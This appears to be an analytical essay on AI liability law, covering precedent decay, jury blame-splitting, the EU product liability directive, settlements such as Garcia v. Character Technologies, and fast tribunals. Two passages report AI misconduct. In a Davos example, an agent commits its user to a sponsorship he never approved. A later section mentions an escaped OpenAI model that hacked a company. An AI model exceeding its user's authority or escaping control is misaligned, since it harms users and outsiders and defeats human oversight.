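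Hospitals also learn from the contents of lawsuits. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed hospital staff across the United States and interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and patient safety. She found that many hospitals study claims against them for weaknesses that their internal reporting has missed. Police departments more often ignore such information. Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) gives one reason why individual officers may not feel the consequences of lawsuits. In 44 large jurisdictions, officers personally paid only 0.02 percent of the money that plaintiffs won in civil rights cases, and their employers paid almost all the rest.

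An AI developer pays its own damages and can change its own product, so it has more reason than a police officer to learn from a lawsuit. But one company's cases may be too few to reveal a pattern. American anaesthetists dealt with this problem in the 1980s by persuading insurers to let them read closed malpractice claims from many hospitals, including claims that had never reached a verdict. *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan et al., 1990) analysed 1,541 of these claims. Breathing problems accounted for 522 of them, and 85 percent of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. The profession had adopted patient-monitoring standards in 1986, and the claims showed which breathing problems monitoring most needed to detect. Settled claims against chatbot developers could be just as useful, if the companies and their insurers let researchers read them.

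## Whether a ruling on one model guides the next

Anaesthetists could learn from old malpractice claims because patients' airways, unlike chatbots, don't change from one year to the next. If an appeals court rules for Daniel 61 months after his fall, the developer may have replaced the chatbot three or even fifteen times by then. The delay matters less if the ruling still applies to the newest version, which depends largely on how general the court's reasoning is.

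### Broad principles and narrow findings

A court in a chatbot case could reach any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | After the developer replaces the model | Use to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot can be a product | Still applies | Almost none |
| A developer must test for self-harm risk before release | Applies again to the new model | Shows that tests are necessary, but not which ones |
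| This filter was inadequate because it read only the last fifty messages | Applies only if the new model has a similar filter | Shows what to fix |

The *Garcia* order, which treated an app as a product for some claims, could apply unchanged to every later version of the app. That matters to lawyers and insurers because it adds another basis for liability, but the order contains no design advice for engineers.

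A duty to test applies to new models too, since the developer must meet it before each release. But the developer still chooses the tests, so Daniel's developer could run thousands of short conversations, find nothing wrong and release the same faulty safeguard. A court could prevent this by requiring test conversations as long as the ones people actually have. That requirement is more useful to an engineer, and it still doesn't depend on how any particular model works.

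The finding about the filter is the easiest to act on and the first to go out of date. If the developer replaces the filter with a second model that reads the whole conversation, the finding no longer describes anything in use. But it can stay relevant after the model it concerned is withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, was still working on its safeguards for long conversations after withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

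Broader rules therefore tend to last longer but give engineers less to work with. Judges also can't just choose how broad a rule to set. Landes and Posner (1976) explain in *Legal Precedent* that a decision creates only the narrowest rule that accounts for its outcome, and that a broader rule usually emerges from a series of decisions on slightly different facts. Daniel's victory might establish only that the developer's safeguard was inadequate for a patient asking about epilepsy tablets. Establishing a general duty to test long conversations could take several more cases, each lasting years, and in each the developer's lawyers could argue that their model is different.

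The same trade-off arises when courts decide what a developer should have foreseen. Nobody can predict the exact sentence that will hurt someone, so some scholars want courts to ask whether failures of that general kind were foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this test can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide fault between the developer and the user.

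Yao proposes looking at what the user authorised. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court could hold that an agent must get its user's approval before making a major financial commitment. That rule would apply to any later agent, whatever model runs it, and an engineer could implement it. But it works because the agent took a distinct step the user had not approved. Daniel's chatbot gave way gradually over three weeks, so a comparable rule would be harder to write.

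### How fast precedents lose value

Landes and Posner treated precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as conditions change. A ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons, for example, is less useful once people drive cars. They expected a broad principle of tort liability to last longer than a ruling that railroads must post flagmen at certain crossings.

To measure the loss, they took a random sample of 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975 and recorded the age of every earlier case that the judges cited. Older cases get fewer citations partly because courts used to write fewer opinions, so the researchers divided the citations to each year's cases by the number of opinions from that year. They assumed that this ratio shrinks at a constant rate d, so that after t years the share of value left is

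e^(−dt)

Suppose judges cite 200 of this year's 2,000 opinions and 67 of the 1,000 from ten years ago. The number cited falls by two-thirds, but the share cited falls only from 10 percent to 6.7 percent, or about 4 percent a year.

Most of their estimates were between 2 and 7 percent a year, but a few fields lost value much faster. The last column follows from their formula.

| Precedents cited by federal appeals courts | Loss per year | Time to lose half their value |
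|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, all subjects | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Other courts, all subjects | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Other courts, torts and contracts | 4.0% | 17 years |
| Other courts, labour law | 11.8% | 6 years |
| Other courts, civil rights | 33.1% | 2 years |

Supreme Court precedents lost value more slowly than those of other courts in 13 of 16 comparisons. Landes and Posner attributed this to the precedents being more general, because the Supreme Court picks cases that raise broader questions. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they didn't measure how broad each ruling was.

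In *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, Black and Spriggs (2013) measured how often judges cited Supreme Court decisions as the decisions aged. Between a decision's first and twentieth years, citations fell by about 81 percent in the Supreme Court and 85 percent in the courts of appeals. Lee Epstein, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that it covered all 6,299 decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms and that much of the decline came in the first few years.

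Black and Spriggs also found that few characteristics of a case had much effect on how quickly it lost value. Cases that the Court had often interpreted, or that were central to its network of citations, lasted somewhat longer, but that advantage mostly disappeared after about a decade. This is a reason not to expect too much from a well-written opinion in Daniel's case.

Even so, these precedents lasted far longer than AI models do. A tort precedent that loses 4 percent of its value a year loses about 7 percent in 21 months, the time GPT-4o spent in ChatGPT. By the time the precedent has lost half its value, a developer that replaces its model every 21 months will have done so about ten times, and one that replaces it every four months about 52 times.

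Citations measure how useful a case is to judges, not to engineers. A judge can cite a decades-old case on the duty of care in a dispute over a chatbot, and the citation will count as evidence that the case is still relevant, even though it contains nothing about software. Judges can also cite a case less often because a newer one repeats its rule, or because the rule is so clear that people stop litigating over it.

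The average rate may not suit AI either. Landes and Posner expected precedents to lose value faster where legislatures are active, and found modest support for this. Civil rights was one such field, but it was also growing unusually fast, and their estimate for it rests on only 43 cases. State legislatures are now passing AI laws, so early AI precedents may lose value faster than ordinary tort rulings. These rates also start from the date of the decision, but a technical finding about Daniel's chatbot would already be five years behind the technology when the appeals court published it.

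### Judging an old model by old knowledge

An engineer can also misread a verdict because negligence depends on what a careful company would have done at the time. Suppose that when Daniel used the chatbot, the check on long conversations would have cost $600,000 and the expected loss without it was $500,000. Under Learned Hand's test, the developer was not careless to leave it out. If the check costs $50,000 by the time of the verdict, a company that leaves it out is careless, even though a jury has just cleared the same design.

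A verdict against a developer is usually a better guide to the next model than a verdict in its favor, so developers should give more weight to the cases that companies lose. A safeguard that was inadequate given what people knew five years ago is probably inadequate now, because knowledge accumulates and precautions tend to get cheaper.

The evidence about the old model may also be gone. To find out how Daniel's chatbot behaved, an expert needs the model's weights, along with the filters, the hidden instructions and any memory of earlier chats. The developer could have changed any of these without changing the model's name. One replay of the conversation proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If the safeguard fails in 3 percent of long conversations, twenty replays have a 54 percent chance of showing no failure, and a hundred replays have about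 a 5 percent chance.

Yao would make the interaction log the main evidence, because researchers can't yet explain a neural network's internal workings reliably enough for a court. Yao would also expect developers to keep detailed logs. In the Davos case, a log could show the step at which the agent exceeded its instructions. Daniel's log shows what the chatbot wrote, but not whether re-checking the conversation every fifty messages would have stopped it. Someone would have to run the old model with the new check to find out. Companies must generally preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but the chatbot's developer might have deleted the model before Daniel's sister read the chat log.

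### How jurors divide the blame

Juries don't usually give reasons for their verdicts, so a developer may try to infer the reasons from the share of fault the jury assigned to it. An experiment from November 2026 suggests that this share can be misleading. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

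The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and the participants divided the fault again without the system. In the last round, they learned how the law turns shares of fault into money and could change their answers while a calculator showed the results.

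Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system more often when its deployer had contributed to the harm. They gave it some blame in about 40 percent of answers about the leaked manuscript, but in 10 percent of those about the weight-loss plan.

When the AI system was no longer an option, its share of the blame often went to someone other than the company. Three participants had started with the same answer about the manuscript: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI system. They then gave these answers:

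| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share of the blame to the company, and the second spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third blamed the company less than before. Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system if answers like the second participant's are counted, and in 27 percent of 95 answers if only shifts beyond a proportional split are counted.

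Daniel was both the user and the victim, so any of the chatbot's blame that didn't go to the developer would go to him. Where the law reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, moving ten percentage points of the chatbot's blame to him would cost him $500,000 of his $5 million in damages. The developer would also see a smaller share of fault and might conclude that the jury had few complaints about its design, even though some jurors had blamed the chatbot itself.

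Requiring jurors to explain their decisions might not help much. Some states deny compensation to victims whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 50 percent. After learning about such a threshold, participants rarely moved their answers across it (10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that hadn't learned about one). Those who did tended to cite the facts of the case and not mention the rule. One lowered the victim's share from 50 percent to 49, just enough to allow compensation, and gave essentially the same reasons as before. So few people crossed the threshold that this is only weak evidence. The participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and deliberate together.

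Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full compensation from any careless deployer or user, so that victims still receive the full amount when a user can't pay. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 24 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI system.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with several of these problems. It applies to products that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It treats software as a product throughout the EU, whereas judges in California have disagreed about whether software is one. Victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. Under the directive, they can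 claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if they still control the product and the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers would normally still control it, so it could be liable if an update weakened a safeguard months after release. Releasing an improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

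The manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a product still under its control, that appears to include knowledge that emerged after release. A developer could then hardly claim that a weakness was undiscoverable if researchers had described it while the chatbot was still running. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of products.

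A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand if necessary. The court must limit disclosure to what is proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
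- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

These rules would help someone in Daniel's position if the developer had retired his chatbot. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a developer that deleted the model in good faith might not trigger the first presumption. The claimant could still argue that the deletion made the defect excessively difficult to prove. But if the court presumes a defect because the company withheld its test reports, it can award compensation without finding out what was wrong with the safeguard, so engineers learn little from the judgment.

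The directive also prevents a company from reducing what it owes the victim by blaming another person who contributed to the harm. A court can still reduce the award if the victim was at fault.

EU directives work mainly through national laws, and not all of those are ready. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and its lawmakers disagree about whether to revive it (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

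The first appellate rulings are probably years away. Suppose a chatbot released in December 2026 injures someone in Munich the following month. If the victim sues within six months, and the trial and the appeal take a year each, the appeals court will rule in mid-2029. If the case takes as long as Daniel's, the ruling will come in early 2032. Some cases will start much later, because victims have three years to sue after they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

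Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. Developers could then find rulings about their competitors' products in one place. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030, when the database may still contain few judgments about AI.

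## Harms that never produce a ruling

The EU's new database can include only disputes that end in a judgment. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) studied which AI disputes reach a written opinion in the United States. They classified 559 federal court opinions and compared them with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The mix of problems in the opinions was very different from the mix in the reported harms.

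### What federal judges write about

The researchers searched GovInfo, the US government's online archive, in April 2026 for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in their first ten pages. They found 727, the oldest from 2006. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI wasn't central to the dispute. The team drew up a list of topics from five random batches of ten cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the rest. Two people checked its work on 50 cases and mostly agreed with it (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

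In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI was only a tool in the litigation. Typically someone had submitted documents written by AI, and the judge had to decide what to do about it. Of the other 342 opinions, 135 concerned intellectual property, and in 57 of those one owner of an AI system was suing another. Only 38 were about harmful conduct, which includes negligence and would include Daniel's case. In 136 of the 342, the opinion mentioned AI without describing the system, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from it.

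The incident database, as it stood in March 2026, had a different emphasis:

| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Closest topic in court | Share of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety, failures and limitations | 26.4% | No clear counterpart | |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | Split among several topics | |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% | Justice and equity | 4.7% |
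| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | No clear counterpart | |
| Privacy and security | 7.7% | Data protection | 9.2% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 0.2% | Intellectual property | 28.8% |

The shares of opinions come from the researchers' topic table, which calculates them out of 469 opinions. Elsewhere the researchers use all 559, which lowers the share for intellectual property to 24.2 percent. Judging by the counts, the smaller total leaves out 90 of the 217 opinions in which AI was only a litigation tool. Leaving out all 217 raises the share for intellectual property to 39 percent.

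Some of the mismatch arises because the database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while courts sort disputes by legal claim. Plaintiffs suing the Norfolk Southern railway alleged that it relied on AI track monitoring instead of physical safety measures such as fences. An engineer might call that a system failure, but Yu and colleagues count it as harmful conduct. Even if all 38 opinions about harmful conduct involved system failures, they would make up only 8 percent of opinions, whereas system failures make up 26 percent of incidents.

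The study also misses many lawsuits. It covers only federal courts, so it excludes the *K.G.M.* verdict, the *Walters* judgment and the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. It misses opinions that use other terms, such as "algorithm". It may have missed the *Garcia* order, because the judge wrote "A.I." throughout the first ten pages and never spelled it out. A language model did most of the sorting, and one person matched the incident categories to the court topics. A lawsuit can also produce several opinions, or none if it settles early. The comparison is therefore good evidence that courts see an unusual selection of AI harms, but it gives a poor estimate of how many they miss.

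### Harms without a plaintiff

A lawsuit needs an identifiable victim. A voter who believes a faked recording may never find out, and the damage to an election isn't specific to any one person. Plaintiffs can sometimes find a different law that fits, as when the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire used a federal law about telephone calls to sue over robocalls that allegedly used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice. A ruling under that law can clarify whom companies may call, but it won't give AI developers guidance on how to prevent voice cloning.

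Class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together, help when each person's loss is too small to justify suing alone. Yu and colleagues found 37 class actions. Most relied on consumer protection law, and only nine included tort claims.

Even an identifiable person usually can't sue for negligence without an injury, which rules out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose Daniel's chatbot gave 300 people the same advice about their tablets. 270 ignored it, 27 stopped taking the tablets but came to no harm, and three had serious accidents. Only Daniel sued, so the court hears about just one of the safeguard's 300 failures, although an engineer would want to know about all of them.

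Federal courts also require standing, meaning a concrete injury to the plaintiff, even if a statute gives the plaintiff a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error. The other 6,332 could not, although their files contained the same mistake. An AI developer could similarly argue that a person lacks standing to sue over a model that would falsely accuse them of a crime if asked, but hasn't yet done so.

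### Defences that end a case early

Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker, rather than a court. If Daniel agreed to such a clause, an arbitrator could still award him $5 million, but the hearing would normally be private and the award wouldn't be a precedent. Someone the chatbot harmed indirectly, such as a pedestrian Daniel hit with his car during a seizure, normally wouldn't be bound by the clause because they never accepted it. Arbitration is therefore more likely to keep users' claims out of court than bystanders' claims.

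A statute can also give the company immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted terrorist content. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks. A chatbot developer has a weaker argument for immunity because its own model writes the replies. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech and on the argument that the app was not a product.

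Other claims fail because the plaintiff can't prove something the law requires. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, for example, generally covers only intentional discrimination. Yu and colleagues suggest this as one reason discrimination is rarer in the opinions than in the database, since intent is hard to prove when the cause is an opaque algorithm. They don't report how many claims each of these obstacles stopped.

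### Why clear-cut cases settle

Most of the remaining cases settle, and the few that reach trial are not typical. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). If both sides expect the same result, they can settle for roughly that amount and save the cost of a trial. They go to trial when the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. In a simple version of their model, p is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, J is the award and C is what a trial would cost both sides together. They go to trial only if

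(p − d) × J > C

Suppose Daniel's case is worth $5 million and a trial would cost $1 million. He and the developer will go to trial only if their estimates of his chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. Once his lawyers have the internal test report, both sides may put his chance at about 90 percent, and they settle. If the report is ambiguous, Daniel may think his chance is 70 percent while the developer thinks it is 40, and the case goes to a jury. Courts therefore see mostly debatable faults, because disputes over the obvious ones, which other developers could most easily fix, tend to end in a private payment.

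Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard is. Later researchers found win rates that vary widely between types of case. The stakes are unlikely to be equal in AI cases anyway, because a developer has to think about future lawsuits and an injured user usually doesn't. If losing to Daniel would cost the developer a further $20 million in similar claims, the condition becomes

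p × $5 million − d × $25 million > $1 million

With Daniel's estimate still at 70 percent, the developer will go to trial only if it puts his chance of winning below 10 percent, and will otherwise settle. If developers judge their chances well, they will win most of the cases that go to trial, and anyone who took those verdicts as typical would think chatbots were safer than they are.

When a plaintiff sues several companies, some may settle while others go to trial. Snap settled confidentially with K.G.M. a week before her trial was due to start, and TikTok agreed to settle hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). The jury later found Meta and YouTube negligent, but it didn't have to decide whether Snapchat and TikTok were also badly designed.

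### *Garcia* from death to bankruptcy

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* got further than most AI injury claims. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took this account from the complaint, and it was never tested at trial.

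His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She named as defendants Character.AI, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked before starting the company and to which they later returned. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The Free Speech Center reported that she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbots' output as speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

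She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly helped build the underlying model. Goldman thought this might expose any company to strict liability if it supplies a language model for someone else's product and that product causes harm. He expected the defendants to challenge the ruling at summary judgment, when a judge can consider evidence, and then on appeal.

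The case ended before either could happen. A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The suits came from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and none of the court documents gave the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

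On October 12, 2026, Character.AI's owner filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company told the court that possible liability from lawsuits had contributed to its problems, but its running costs were probably a bigger cause. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which drew on 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone had cost $10 million a month in 2025. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that a few lawsuits can destroy an otherwise healthy AI company.

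Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to people who haven't yet won their cases. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Character.AI also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer generally doesn't have to pay for injuries that happened under the old owner, and the victims share the available money with the other creditors. The winning bids were a little over $32 million for the platform and its AI models, and $20 million from Disney for assets that include a licence to some of the technology. The company entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

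Evidence may also become harder to find. The buyer will receive adult users' chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This protects children's privacy, but a family that first connects a child's injury to the app a year from now might have to get the chat log from a company that no longer has a business.

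### What the case left behind

Future plaintiffs can still cite the May 2025 order, although no other court has to follow it. It helps them on product defects, the duty of care and the liability of companies that help build the model. But the case never established whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, or which safeguards would have been enough. No appeals court considered Goldman's objection that nobody can separate the defects in a chatbot app from what its chatbots say.

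Defenders of litigation can reply that the case had an effect before it settled, because engineers, lawyers and senators could all learn from it. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, called the order a "clear signal" to AI companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster quoted the judge's reasoning in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* and expected plaintiffs' lawyers to keep pushing to expand strict liability. Garcia's written testimony to the Senate in September 2025 cited her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and the judge's order.

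But none of them could learn what the company's own tests had shown. Settlements don't have to keep such information secret. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, for example, makes agreements unenforceable to the extent they conceal a public hazard, though it is less clear how far federal courts must apply it. The law would stop Daniel's developer from using a settlement to silence him about a dangerous safeguard, but it wouldn't require anyone to publish the test report.

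The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a settlement often reflects the parties' resources more than the merits of the case. The poorer side may need money at once, be unable to pay for a trial, or lack the information to predict the result. Fiss also thought that judges have a public duty to interpret and enforce the values in the Constitution and in statutes. When the parties settle, the court loses the chance to do so, and people outside the case go without a ruling.

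Fiss was thinking especially of disputes such as school desegregation, where a court order could change a public institution. His argument is weaker for an injured person who mainly wants compensation. If the developer offers Daniel $4 million now, he has little reason to prefer a 70 percent chance of $5 million in three years. Nor did Garcia owe other families several more years in court. But neither side has to consider what a ruling would be worth to everyone else, so the parties will settle many cases that the public would benefit from seeing decided.

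### When the first case is the catastrophe

Courts can miss many harms and still teach developers something, as long as similar harms keep happening. Suppose a fault would injure 1,000 people, one every few days for ten years. Five years after the first injury, a court rules on it, and every developer then fixes the fault. The ruling protects about 500 people, but it would have protected no one if the fault had injured all 1,000 in one afternoon.

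Developers need warnings before a catastrophe, and many of those warnings will be near misses. The company that an escaped OpenAI model hacked in July 2026 had an injury it could sue over. If OpenAI had stopped the model as it was escaping, the test environment would have had the same weakness, but there would have been no outside victim and almost certainly no lawsuit. The punitive damages Weil proposes wouldn't cover near misses either, because they depend on someone being injured first.

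Yu and colleagues began their classification with a list of policy problems that included certifying AI systems as safe. They found no court opinions on certification, and they note that courts aren't equipped to issue safety certificates.

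## Faster tribunals, deadlines and interim orders

A decision within six weeks of an injury would reach the developer while people were still using even a short-lived model. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for about four months, and GPT-4o for 21. A faster forum can therefore prevent more injuries even if it is much less accurate. For example, a fault might injure ten people a month in a model with 21 months left in use. A forum that decides after one month and orders a repair in 70 percent of the cases that deserve one would prevent 140 injuries on average. A forum that takes 16 months and orders a repair in 95 percent of those cases would prevent about 48. A court that takes 37 months would prevent none, unless the fault had carried over to a later model.

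This leaves out the harm of ordering a company to withdraw a feature that was safe. But a fast forum can make its orders provisional and let a court correct them later. If the forum is also cheap to use, people can bring claims too small to justify a lawsuit, so developers hear about more faults.

### A chatbot before an online tribunal

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 and decides small claims of up to C$5,000, almost entirely online. One claim concerned a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt consulted it on November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died. It told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the refund and didn't get it.

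In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, fifteen months after the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

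The tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the main evidence was a screenshot. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would exclude. When Air Canada offered no figure for the bereavement fare, Rivers inferred that its evidence wouldn't have helped it, and used the C$380 that Moffatt recalled from a phone call. Moffatt's damages were C$20 too low, based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision.

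The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision therefore doesn't explain why the answer was wrong, or even whether a language model wrote it. Engineers could learn almost nothing from the ruling, although it showed lawyers that a company can't disclaim responsibility for what its chatbot says. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, Air Canada had already admitted the "misleading words" and noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

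The Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes its final decisions in small claims, but they have little force as precedent. In one dispute, a tribunal member described earlier decisions as persuasive but not binding.

The law requires the tribunal to work quickly but doesn't set a number of days, and the tribunal has become much slower. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) reports a median of 57 days for small claims. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* gives a median of 198 days for the year to March 2025. New disputes had risen by 66 percent in three years, and the tribunal's funding hadn't kept up. The 198-day median understates the wait for a final decision, because most small claims end in a settlement, a withdrawal or a default, and only 23 percent reached a final decision. Final decisions can take about two years (Lopez, the tribunal's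 chair, in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*), which is longer than GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT.

The tribunal still resolves cases about intimate images shared without consent quickly, in a median of 42 days. It puts these cases first and skips the negotiation stage, and a case manager helps the applicant gather evidence from the start. The applicant can then send the order to websites to get the image removed. A similar procedure might suit a dangerous chatbot feature, since the harm continues until someone switches it off. But the tribunal keeps most of its intimate-image decisions private to protect the people involved, so other companies can't learn from them.

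### Pay now, argue later

Britain has a much stricter deadline for building disputes. Under the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, either party to a construction contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator has 28 days to decide, plus another 14 if the party that referred the dispute agrees, or longer if both sides do. The UK Supreme Court has summed up the goal as "pay now, argue later". The loser must comply straight away but can still take the dispute to court or arbitration.

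*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports questionnaire responses from 166 people involved in adjudication. Of those who answered the question on timing, only 16 percent said cases typically finished within 28 days, while 48 percent said 29 to 42 days and 32 percent said 43 to 75. That is still far quicker than the English county courts, where larger claims took a median of 54.3 weeks to reach trial in early 2026 (Legal Futures, *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*).

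Most losers seem to pay rather than argue. Just over half the respondents said that none of their disputes had gone to litigation or arbitration in the past year. When a loser refuses to comply, the winner can ask a specialist court to enforce the decision. Nazzini and Godhe found that the court enforced the decision in full in 77 percent of 219 reported judgments since October 2011.

Construction adjudicators are often surveyors, engineers or architects, and they can investigate the facts themselves. Courts accept that adjudicators will make mistakes. In a 2005 appeal, quoted in Fenwick Elliott's *Carillion Construction Limited -v- Devonport Royal Dockyard Ltd*, Lord Justice Chadwick wrote that getting a decision quickly had become more important than getting the right one.

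This approach suits the usual disputes. The most common are "smash-and-grab" claims, in which a contractor demands the full amount of a bill because the client missed the deadline for challenging it. The adjudicator may need little more than the contract and the dates on a few notices. For smaller disputes, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors offers one procedure that limits each submission to a single binder and another that produces a brief decision within 14 days. Cases take longer mainly because they are complex.

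Companies also dispute whether the adjudicator has the power to decide. Fenwick Elliott (2026) reports that they raise such objections in more than half the cases that don't settle, though fewer than a quarter of the objections succeed. An AI developer facing a 28-day deadline would probably raise similar objections.

Adjudication is confidential. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Success, trends, and reforms of adjudication in the UK* describes an industry survey in which 58 percent of participants opposed publishing decisions to develop a system of precedent. If an adjudicator finds that a builder's designs are unsafe, the builder's competitors normally won't hear about it unless the case reaches a court.

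### Two deadlines set by Congress

The United States has had a separate forum for vaccine injuries since 1988. People hurt by a covered vaccine generally have to file a claim there before they can sue the manufacturer. Special masters, officers of the Court of Federal Claims, decide the cases without a jury. They can accept informal evidence, and neither side has an automatic right to discovery. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and a tax on each dose funds the compensation. For injuries on an official list, the law also presumes that the vaccine was the cause. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for example, the government has to pay unless it shows that something else was responsible.

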